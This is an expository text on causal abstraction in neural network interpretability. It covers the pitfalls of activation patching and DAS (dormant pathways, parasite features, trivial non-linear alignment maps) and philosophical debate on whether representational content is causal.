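The network answers A if any of these units is positive and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. No natural input activates u₃.

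To steer from B to A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, but u₁ and u₂ are still 0, so the output comes entirely from u₃. If we move the activation to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are 0 and the output returns to B. The steering therefore worked only because it moved the activation outside the natural range, and it is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

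Experiments may also miss the side effects. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a number supplied by the context. After the steering, the network answers A if that number is below 0.75 and C if it is higher. Without the steering, the number would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. An experiment would miss this change if the number stayed below 0.75 in every context tested.

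Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS training loss to reduce divergence. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that represents "August" and "three months". The term penalizes the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with those two values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a simulated task, a version of the term reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training data. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is smaller, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

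### Parasite features

A learned map can also connect two directions that a network uses for unrelated purposes. *Parasite Features* describes maps that join one direction, which separates the inputs, to another, which controls the output.

The paper's main example is a rule on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". No English speaker follows this rule, and neither does a competent language model, but we can still construct a patch that makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

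Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and one for number, which leads to "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Then "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). With an invertible linear map, patching one variable has the form

h′ = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)]w,

where r is the direction that the patch reads from, w is the direction that it writes to, and r·w = 1. We can choose r = (1, 0), which reads gender, and w = (1, 1), which writes to both coordinates. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" then adds 2w and gives (1, 1), so the verb becomes "are".

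A rotation has less freedom, because it must read and write along the same direction. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 would move "the man" only to (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". The patch could still move it across the boundary if the two genders were further apart.

The researchers tried this on Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates. Patching with this map made subject gender control the verb's number, most strongly at layer 4, and the effect was larger than with a rotation alone. They found similar maps in other models.

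They also prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions:

- Some direction separates the two classes of input with a clear gap.
- Moving far enough one way along another direction always produces one output, and moving far enough the other way always produces the other.
- Activations within each class are close enough together along the separating direction that a patch between two inputs of the same class leaves the output alone, while a patch between classes changes it.

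The two directions must not be parallel, but nothing requires the network to connect them. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The proof also requires the unpatched network to give the same answers as the algorithm, since patches within a class are meant to leave the output unchanged. Pythia-1B doesn't meet this condition for the gender rule, because it doesn't write "The woman are" without patching. Its ordinary behaviour is therefore enough to refute the claim that it follows the rule, and the researchers regard this parasite as benign. A parasite is more dangerous when the model already gives the right answers and the proposed algorithm is plausible.

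### Carrying the one

Addition is one such case. When people add 27 and 64, the last digits sum to 11, so they carry a one and get 91. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that language models also use a carry variable, which is 1 when the last digits sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. It is 0 for 18 + 11. If the hypothesis is right, patching the variable's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

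Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of these problems, but rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. The more flexible map found one at layer 20, where patching changed the tens digit as predicted. We might conclude that the model carries the one and that rotations were too restrictive to show it.

The researchers tested this by removing both coordinates that the linear part of the map uses. The model's accuracy on addition was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before the ablation and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. If the last digits are random, 45% of problems require a carry, so removing a variable that controlled the tens digit should have lowered accuracy far more. The researchers call the result strong evidence and not proof, because self-repair could hide some of the damage.

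They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9, and it did so with at least 96.6% accuracy. A carry in real addition never changes the answer by amounts like 3. Since the method succeeds just as readily with these amounts, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries the one.

The same approach also worked on a sentiment task. After "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the model should call the sentiment positive because of the adjectives. The researchers learned a map that made the sentence's topic control the answer instead, so patching in an activation from a sentence about food made "negative" more likely. On average, patching between topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by 37.

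The reply by Wu and colleagues doesn't fully meet this objection. They defended directions that overlap with dimensions the network ignores, but the network can use both halves of a parasite. The objection is that it doesn't use one half to set the other. *Parasite Features* doesn't precisely define when two directions are unrelated in this sense. It suggests that they count as unrelated if they concern unrelated features, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one doesn't alter the effect of the other. The carry and the tens digit are obviously related, so the verdict on them depends on the ablation and the other experiments.

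### When a part does more than the whole

Intervening on a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS, which learns such directions, typically scores two to three times as high as whole-activation patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how changing one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the entire activation that contains it.

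Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, patching the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ, and patching along a unit vector d changes it by (g·d)(d·Δ). If we split the activation into perpendicular parts, the approximate effects of patching each part add up to the approximate effect of patching the whole.

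For example, if g = (2, −1) and Δ = (3, 4), patching the first coordinate changes the output by 6, patching the second changes it by −4, and patching both changes it by 2. Patching the first coordinate alone has three times the effect of patching both only because it leaves out the second coordinate's opposing effect. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

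For a single pair of inputs, the direction with the largest effect, v, lies halfway between g and Δ. The three-unit network is an extreme case. For h₁ and h₂ alone, Δ is (4, 0) and g is (0, 2). These are perpendicular, so patching both units doesn't change the output, but patching along v raises it by 4.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted output, so it favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, a direction learned with cross-entropy moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then changed only the training objective, rewarding directions for matching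 the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, the learned directions' effects fell close to the effect of replacing the input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that cross-entropy DAS exceeded whole-activation patching at most of the places they tested inside the networks, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess came from changes to attention. They conclude that DAS's lead on CausalGym is an excess of this kind and doesn't mean that DAS found a better place to intervene.

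The excess doesn't prove an illusion, because intervening on a direction the network really uses can also have a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the full activation faithful, yet in the GPT-2 experiments, intervening on it reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

### Checking a learned direction

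One check is to remove the direction and see whether the network still performs the task, but the result depends on how much we remove. If we remove only the coordinate along v in the three-unit network, an input of 5 gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. It falls because the ablation disturbs the dormant unit, so the drop doesn't show that the network needs v. If we instead remove the whole plane that contains h₁ and h₂, the output stays at 5. The carry experiment removed a plane in this way, and its random controls also had two dimensions.

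Makelov and colleagues applied the same idea to patching. They learned 100 directions in GPT-2's MLP, split each into its connected and disconnected parts, and patched the whole 200-dimensional space these parts span. The reduction in preference fell from 62% to 17%. In the full activation, the same procedure changed the reduction only from 190% to 200%.

Patching the whole component is an easy comparison to run because it requires no training. If a direction in an MLP has a large effect and the whole MLP has none, either the direction works through a dormant path or something else in the MLP normally cancels it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend whole-activation patching as the reference for every learned effect. This comparison suits tasks in which the patched network should give the source's answer, but it is less useful for a variable like the carry in addition. Copying everything from "18 and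 11" into "27 and 64" should produce 29, whereas copying only the carry should produce 81.

We can also look at where natural activations lie in the space the map found. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, both classes of input lie in a middle region where the output doesn't change. The classes differ along one diagonal, but the output depends on the perpendicular one, so moving from one class to the other never leaves the middle region.

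In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues learned in the full activation had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the attention of the heads that copy the name. Random directions would give about 0.03. Only the heads that earlier work had identified as sending the signal made contributions along the learned direction that depended on the order of the names. This evidence comes from runs without patching, so the patch can't have created it.

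The MLP direction did badly on a similar test. The MLP's output along the direction that the later heads respond to hardly varied with the order of the names before patching, but varied strongly afterward. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, checking for units that only the intervention activates, and repeating the experiment in different contexts. These precautions are more likely to detect a dormant path than a parasite, because a parasite may write to a direction that is active on other inputs, in which case the patched activation may fall within the natural range.

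## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation can make a network appear to follow a rule that it doesn't use. Long before researchers began patching language models, philosophers asked whether it means anything to say that a physical system carries out one computation and not another. We face the same problem if we allow any invertible map.

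### Rocks and automata

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the best-known versions of the problem to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), whose "triviality" arguments target loose definitions of implementing a computation. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, on and off, and a rock warming in the sun passes through 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 degrees. If we count 10.1 and 10.3 as "on" and 10.2 and 10.4 as "off", the rock goes through the machine's states in the right order. We could match it just as easily to any other sequence of four states. If implementing a computation requires only a matching sequence of states, the rock implements nearly every computation.

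David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this kind of matching ignores the causal structure of a computation. On his account, a computation's state is a list of values, one for each part of the computation. A physical system implements the computation only if it has corresponding parts that affect one another in the corresponding ways. For example, if a machine turns on a lamp whenever a switch is on, the system needs one part for the switch and another for the lamp, and changing the first must change the second. The rock's temperatures are only a record of what happened, so they don't show what would have happened if some part of the rock had been different.

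Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's demand, because it tests whether changing the matched parts has the right effects.

### A match by look-up table

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this isn't enough to rule out trivial matches if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- We can list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with all finite texts.
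- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly on every patch that copies values from runs on other inputs. The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, much as Nikolaou and colleagues did. The third can fail in theory when a model has many more words in its vocabulary than dimensions, but it seems to hold in practice.

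The proof works by building a kind of look-up table. In the two-pairs task, suppose the algorithm's only intermediate variable is whether the first pair matches. Since we can list the inputs, we can number the activations they produce. The map gives activation number n the coordinates (n, n), and the first coordinate stands for the variable. Either coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can work out from it whether the first pair matches.

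Let the base input be ABCC, with coordinates (1, 1), and the source be AABC, with coordinates (2, 2). The correct answer for both inputs is no. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (2, 1). No input produces these coordinates, so we can choose which activation they stand for. The algorithm predicts yes, because the source's first pair matches and so does the base's second pair. We therefore let (2, 1) stand for an activation that no input produces and that makes the network answer yes.

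We can do the same for every other swap without running out of activations. If one activation clearly produces an answer, all sufficiently similar activations produce it too. There are uncountably many of these activations and only countably many swaps. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and covers swaps of several variables.

Every patch now has the predicted effect, but only because we used the algorithm to decide what each patch should do. The network might never compare the first two objects separately. We could also match it to an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object by filling in the table differently.

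Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. The new coordinates are separate parts that we can set independently, and setting them has the effects the algorithm requires, so the match has the causal structure the rock lacked. However, the theorem is less sweeping in that it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network.

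### Matching untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using distributed alignment search (DAS) with reversible neural networks in place of rotations. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps not used in training.

They started with three-layer networks that had learned the two-pairs task. With linear maps, they reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the algorithm that compares both pairs fits well in the first layer and much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so where the comparisons appeared to happen depended on the kind of map.

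The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. Guessing would give about 50%. The theorem doesn't predict this result, since it assumes that the network solves the task. A sufficiently powerful map can apparently solve much of the task itself, by comparing the objects and choosing an activation that leads to the right answer.

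The exception was the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, for which IIA stayed near 50% in trained networks even with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55% even on its training data. They conclude that their maps were too small to store such a complicated function. The trained network may also have made matching harder by placing inputs with the same two comparison results close together. In its first layer, the closest pair of activations with the same results was about twenty times closer than the closest pair with different results. In the input, it was about two times closer.

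This exception affects how far we take the theorem. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but that is true only of this algorithm. The maps for the algorithms based on comparing pairs were quite learnable.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

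With non-linear maps, this algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly. It also matched the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though less well than their untrained versions. The 410M model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

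### Why not allow only linear maps?

The last result appears to favor linear maps, since they seem to detect the algorithm only in a model that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but can't justify it formally. They also note that IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

A further experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The networks received three pairs of objects, and their task was to output yes if the middle pair and at least one outer pair matched. One algorithm stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. Another stores whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, but some swaps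 would affect them differently.

Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one algorithm or the other. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use fitted it perfectly in the second layer, while the other had an IIA of about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly, so only linear maps could identify the right one. However, the training had forced each network to store the algorithm's variables in particular neurons, which is an ideal case for linear maps. A network trained without this constraint might store them in a more complicated way.

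The dilemma in the paper's title is about which maps to allow. We learn almost nothing about the network from a match if we allow any map. Allowing only linear maps makes a match informative, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

There is some evidence against that assumption. Some recurrent networks store position in an activation's magnitude, and some language models arrange the weekdays in a loop. Sutter and colleagues also cite a finding that language models place numbers on a helix. But linear maps can still capture some curved arrangements. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that everything in it can be swapped, even if no single direction would be enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable in a way that linear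 maps cannot capture.

Requiring a map to be linear doesn't rule out spurious matches, because some linear maps are flexible enough to connect unrelated directions. *Parasite Features* recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, but rigorously checking whether the pathways they find are spurious.

There was a similar argument over probes. Pimentel, who rejected Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes, also worked on the new theorem, which revives that worry for interventions. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers debating probes never agreed on how to balance accuracy against complexity, and they recommend choosing maps case by case.

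### Predicting what happens next

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. On an interventionist view of causation, a map we can use to make a network behave like an algorithm is all we could ask for, because with it we can work out what would happen if we changed any of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

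We usually observe only a small part of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do in other cases. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with a pair of shapes and a pair of smiling or frowning faces. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, she may have represented whether two faces have the same expression, but not sameness in general.

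The map in the theorem can't support predictions like these, because building it requires knowing every input and every swap in advance. Sutter and colleagues describe it as "a form of extreme overfitting" and suggest that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction.

They tested this with the sentences about Juana and Kristi. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test names were all different, even complex maps no longer matched the untrained 410M model, so the earlier perfect matches had apparently depended on the shared names. In the fully trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps fitted fairly well.

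Generalisation to new inputs does not by itself solve the problem. In the two-pairs task, the objects are random vectors, so new inputs contain new objects, and non-linear maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. Testing on new inputs rules out a map that has memorised a table, but the map could still have learned to compare objects itself. The test inputs need to differ from the training data in ways that the map couldn't have learned to handle on its own.

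A stronger test is whether a match predicts something researchers did not train it to predict. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used matches to predict when a language model's answers would be right. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two others. They used ordinary questions to find the activations that carry the algorithm's variables, then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing dollars with lira. These changes made the models less accurate.

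Suppose the model answers "yes" when asked whether an item's price of 8 lira is between 5 and 10 lira. Huang and colleagues' best method copies the activations for the algorithm's variables from this run into runs on several ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. If the model tends to answer "yes" in the patched runs too, it seems to have reached its original answer through the same variables it uses for ordinary questions, and the method predicts that the answer is right. If it doesn't, it probably reached its original answer another way, and the method predicts a mistake.

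Under such changes, this method raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier approaches, which relied on the model's confidence or on probes chosen without causal analysis. On ordinary questions, methods based on causal variables did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. So knowing which variables a model uses was most valuable where the model was least reliable, as Geiger, Harding and Icard would hope. The results support the view that the linear maps found something the models use. But because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, the results do not show that a non-linear map would have predicted less well.

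### More than one explanation

Even a match that generalises may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations are *identifiable*, a statistical term meaning that only one fits the evidence. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

They found that explanations were not identifiable in any of their experiments. Different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of its activations. So even if we settle on an algorithm, we may not know which activations carry its variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly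 notes that exact transformations don't specify where the network represents each variable.

This is a problem for claims about content. Suppose one match implies that an activation represents whether two objects are the same, and another implies that it represents only which answer to give. If both matches pass every test we have run, those tests give us no reason to prefer one content over the other.

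In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without choosing a particular one. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other network as to its original. Their score is 1 when similarity can't distinguish the two networks' variants and 0 when it always can.

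To check the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and produced 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting algorithm and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01.

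On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, similarity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different components for the task. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. Their method doesn't require naming the algorithm, but it still depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

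### Dead salmon and random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

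Interpretability methods can produce similar results. In the paper's example, a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but random weights still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews.

One remedy is to run the same method on a network with the same design but random weights, and to count only the difference between the two results as evidence. For probes, the paper reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller. Researchers can also use a partly trained version of the network for comparison, or randomise only some of its layers.

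In the Pythia experiments, non-linear maps fitted the untrained and trained 410M models about equally well when the names were familiar, so that match is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. When the names were new, the maps fitted only the trained model, which is evidence of something the model learned. We may therefore be able to use non-linear maps if we test them on suitably different inputs and compare the results with an untrained network.

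Beating a random network is still "a low bar", as the paper puts it. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, non-linear maps often reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks, but they reached nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm on trained ones, so the wrong algorithm would have passed the comparison. Training had given the networks something, such as information about which pairs matched, that made both algorithms easier to map onto them.

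The paper suggests different remedies depending on why several explanations fit. When the data are too limited to decide between them, it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation we allow, for example by preferring simpler ones. In other cases, the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, as when backup components take over after an ablation. We can't identify the pathway the network relies on by preferring simpler explanations, so we need more targeted interventions.

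Feucht and colleagues, for example, patched representations from questions about months into addition prompts. A map that had only memorised which month each swap should produce would not be expected to make the model output 14.

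## Whether changing an activation shows that its content matters

Suppose an experiment avoids every problem described so far. The edit turns a singular subject into a plural one and changes nothing else, it works through the path the network normally uses, and it fails on an untrained network. We could then conclude that the network relies on a state that carries information about the subject. But the researcher only replaced some values in an activation, and the later layers only did arithmetic with the new values. The result would apparently have been the same whatever those values represented.

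### Two networks with the same weights

We can make this objection precise with the small network for the two-pairs task. Its units h₁ and h₂ have equal values if the first pair of inputs matches, and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. Suppose we build two copies with identical weights. One receives shapes, coded as 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, and the other receives tones, coded as 0 for low and 1 for high. In the first copy, equal values of h₁ and h₂ then represent that two shapes are the same, while in the second they represent that two tones are the same.

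Every intervention, whether ablation, patching or steering, has the same result in both copies, so we couldn't use one to tell which copy we were working on. If patching h₁ and h₂ switches the answer from no to yes in one copy, it does the same in the other. The contents could have been different without changing the effect, like the meaning of the soprano's words.

Another way of coding the inputs changes whether the state represents sameness at all, so it isn't enough to reply that both copies represent sameness and differ only in what is the same. If the first and third inputs are 1 for a black object and 0 for a white one, and the second and fourth are the reverse, equal codes stand for objects of different colours. Equal values of h₁ and h₂ then represent a difference. With the same weights, the network still does the same task and gets every answer right, because the pairs are related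 in the same way whether both match or both differ.

In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien describes the corresponding problem about people as a conflict between three widely held claims that cannot all be true. The claims are that mental states cause behaviour because of what they represent, that what they represent depends partly on things outside the brain, and that the brain causes behaviour only through its own internal properties. Figdor argues that contents that depend on things outside the brain can be causes in a computational model of the mind, but observes that most writers on the subject deny this. Even Yetman, who defends the view that language models have representations, says that information itself "plays no causal role". For Yetman, a system uses information if its behaviour depends, in a way that fits the content, on the state that carries the information. For example, someone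 uses a map's information when navigating by it, but not when soaking up spilled milk with it.

Causal abstraction doesn't remove the problem, because it has to start with some contents. When Geiger, Harding and Icard describe how a child might solve the two-pairs task, they assume that the inputs already represent shapes and faces and that the output already represents yes or no. They need these assumptions to say that B₂, the variable for the second pair, represents that two faces have the same expression. They openly set aside the question of how the inputs and outputs get their contents. This is a reasonable simplification, but the assumed contents are exactly what differs between our two copies. If we assume tones instead of faces, the same algorithm and patches give B₂ a different content.

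The objection applies to language models too. BERT receives words as numeric codes. If another system had BERT's weights but used the same codes for musical notes, Hao and Linzen's edit would change its outputs in the same way, although nothing in it would represent a grammatical subject.

### Content as causal role

We could answer that a state's content depends on its causal role, meaning what normally produces it and what it normally leads to. Geiger, Harding and Icard draw on a long philosophical tradition that takes this view. On their account, B₂ represents sameness because matching faces produce one of its values and the output depends on that value in the right way. The units that correspond to a variable inherit its content, so in the small network h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the faces match. If we patch these units, we put the network into a state with a different causal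 role, and so change what it represents.

How well this works depends on what the role includes. If it includes only what happens inside the network, the copies for shapes and tones have the same contents, so they are no longer an example for the objection. But this leaves very little content, since the coding for black and white objects showed that what happens inside the network doesn't even settle whether a state represents sameness or difference. Philosophers call this kind of content *narrow*. According to O'Brien, the main complaint against it is that a thought about an apple should be about a fruit, not about a role or a function. If the role also includes the sources of the inputs, the two copies have different contents, but no intervention on their activations affects the part of the role that differs.

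The reply also explains very little. If representing plurality means normally being caused by plural subjects and normally causing plural verbs, then saying that the verb is plural because of what the state represents adds little to saying that the state had its usual effect. It does add that plural subjects normally cause the state, which would be false if the state depended on the nearest noun instead.

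A role is also only as definite as the algorithm that describes it. If we allow any alignment map, a network's states could have nearly any role. For example, in the circuit whose variable D₂ computes the answer directly from the inputs, setting B₁ involves rewiring D₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle can't simply be a set of values in the circuit. We would have to think of it in terms of operations on the circuit, which are a strange kind of vehicle.

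### Red and scarlet

A different defence of content starts from a general principle about causes. *Proportionality* (2021) explains it with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its specific shade, because any other shade of red would also have made her peck.

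Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states the principle in terms of *screening off*. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened if the first had occurred without the second. Redness screens off scarletness because the peck would still have happened if the color had been red but not scarlet. Yablo also treats redness as a part of scarletness, since nothing can be scarlet without being red. A cause must screen off anything it is a part of, and must not be screened off by any of its own parts.

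Suppose that a coordinate λ lies between 1 and 4 for plural subjects and between −4 and −1 for singular ones, and that the later layers respond only to whether it is positive. For a certain plural subject, λ is 1.3. If we patch in 3.7 from another plural subject, the verb stays plural, but if we patch in −2.1 from a singular subject, it becomes singular. The verb is therefore plural because λ is positive, and the exact value of 1.3 is more specific than necessary, just as scarlet is when any shade of red would have the same effect.

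If the output depends on a state's content, swapping in a state with different content should change the output, and swapping in one with the same content should not. If swapping one plural subject's state for another's often changed the verb, the model would be responding to something more specific than plurality. Tests of causal abstraction already include both kinds of swap.

However, a positive λ is still a fact about the vehicle. The experiment shows how general our description of the vehicle should be, but the objector can accept this and still argue that a positive λ screens off the content. The verb would have been plural even if a positive λ had represented something else. Yablo discusses the same threat using a person who wants water and reaches out a hand. On a planet where a different liquid takes the place of water, someone with identical internal states would want that liquid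 and make the same movement.

Yablo replies that the principle rules out a cause only if one of its own parts screens it off. If we define a representation partly by its vehicle, as "a positive λ that represents plurality", then the positive λ is a part of it and would have been enough. But "some state or other that represents plurality" doesn't include any particular vehicle. To rule this out, the objector needs a much stronger principle, on which a cause must screen off every other candidate and no other candidate may screen it off. Yablo calls this *superproportionality* and argues that hardly any cause could satisfy it. If each candidate is as likely as not to screen off each of the others, the chance that none of n candidates survives is

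(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ,

which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five.

These are crude estimates, as Yablo says, but neural networks give a simpler reason to reject superproportionality. Once we fix every activation at layer 9, changes at layer 8 don't affect the output. Layer 9 therefore screens off layer 8, yet nobody concludes that layer 8 has no effect on the verb.

This defence shows only that content could be a cause. Whether it is the best-proportioned cause depends on what we want to explain. Yablo quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pointed out that a cat might want to get onto a roof in many different brain states, which no manageable anatomical description could capture. These states share a relation to the roof. Yetman similarly argues that a purely neurobiological account would need a different explanation for each of the many conditions under which a squirrel reaches a bird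 feeder.

Within one layer of one network, we may be able to describe the states that represent plurality simply and without mentioning content, for example as states with a positive λ. But the directions can differ between layers, and models as different as BERT and Pythia have no common set of coordinates. Their states are alike in their relation to plural subjects. Content is therefore more useful for generalising about many networks than for explaining how one network produced one verb.

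*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that we shouldn't rely on proportionality at all to defend the causal power of the mental. One difficulty is that a detailed variable can do everything a coarser one does. If we know the exact value of λ, we also know whether it is positive, so we can predict the verb just as well. It isn't obvious that proportionality requires us to cite the coarser cause, though it may allow us to.

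### Changing content without changing the vehicle

Another worry is that we can never intervene on content alone, since every edit that changes the content from "plural" to "singular" also changes the activation. Woodward's account requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the cause we are testing, but the change in activation seems able to affect the outcome without going through the content.

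*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* addresses a version of this worry about patterns of activity across many neurons. It argues that these patterns can be causes in their own right, and that whether they pass the test depends on which other variables we have to hold fixed. For example, warming the air in a balloon makes the balloon expand, even though we can't warm the air while holding fixed the motion of every molecule. The paper also argues that researchers can intervene on the particular content of these patterns and that the output changes accordingly.

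The comparison with temperature works well for a property such as having a positive λ, because the exact value of λ determines whether it is positive, just as the motion of the molecules determines the temperature. It works less well for content, because an activation doesn't determine its own content. In the copies for shapes and tones, we changed the content and kept the vehicle the same by changing what the input codes stood for. We can also change the vehicle and keep the content, for example by rotating an activation and adjusting the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. Content and vehicle can therefore vary separately, but this doesn't help the case that content matters, because the output stays the same when only the content changes.

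Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that a change of content would change the system itself. In macaque brains, some cells that help recognise faces respond to their shape. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat but each emits its own sound, and that the cells come to respond to these sounds, which later brain areas can decode. The animal would then either fail to recognise faces or recognise them by a different strategy. This is convincing if the cells process sounds differently from shapes. But every step of the calculation is the same in our two copies, so a "different strategy" could mean only that the inputs have a different source, which the objector has already accepted.

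### Explaining success

We can ask why a network's answer was right, as well as why the network gave it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whom Yetman quotes, holds that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior". Suppose the second pair matches in the copy that receives codes for shapes. The correct answer is then yes if the first pair matches too. We can set h₁ and h₂ to indicate a match or a mismatch, whatever the shapes are.

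| First pair of shapes | What h₁ and h₂ indicate | Output | Is the output correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Yes | Correct |
| Match | Mismatch | No | Wrong |
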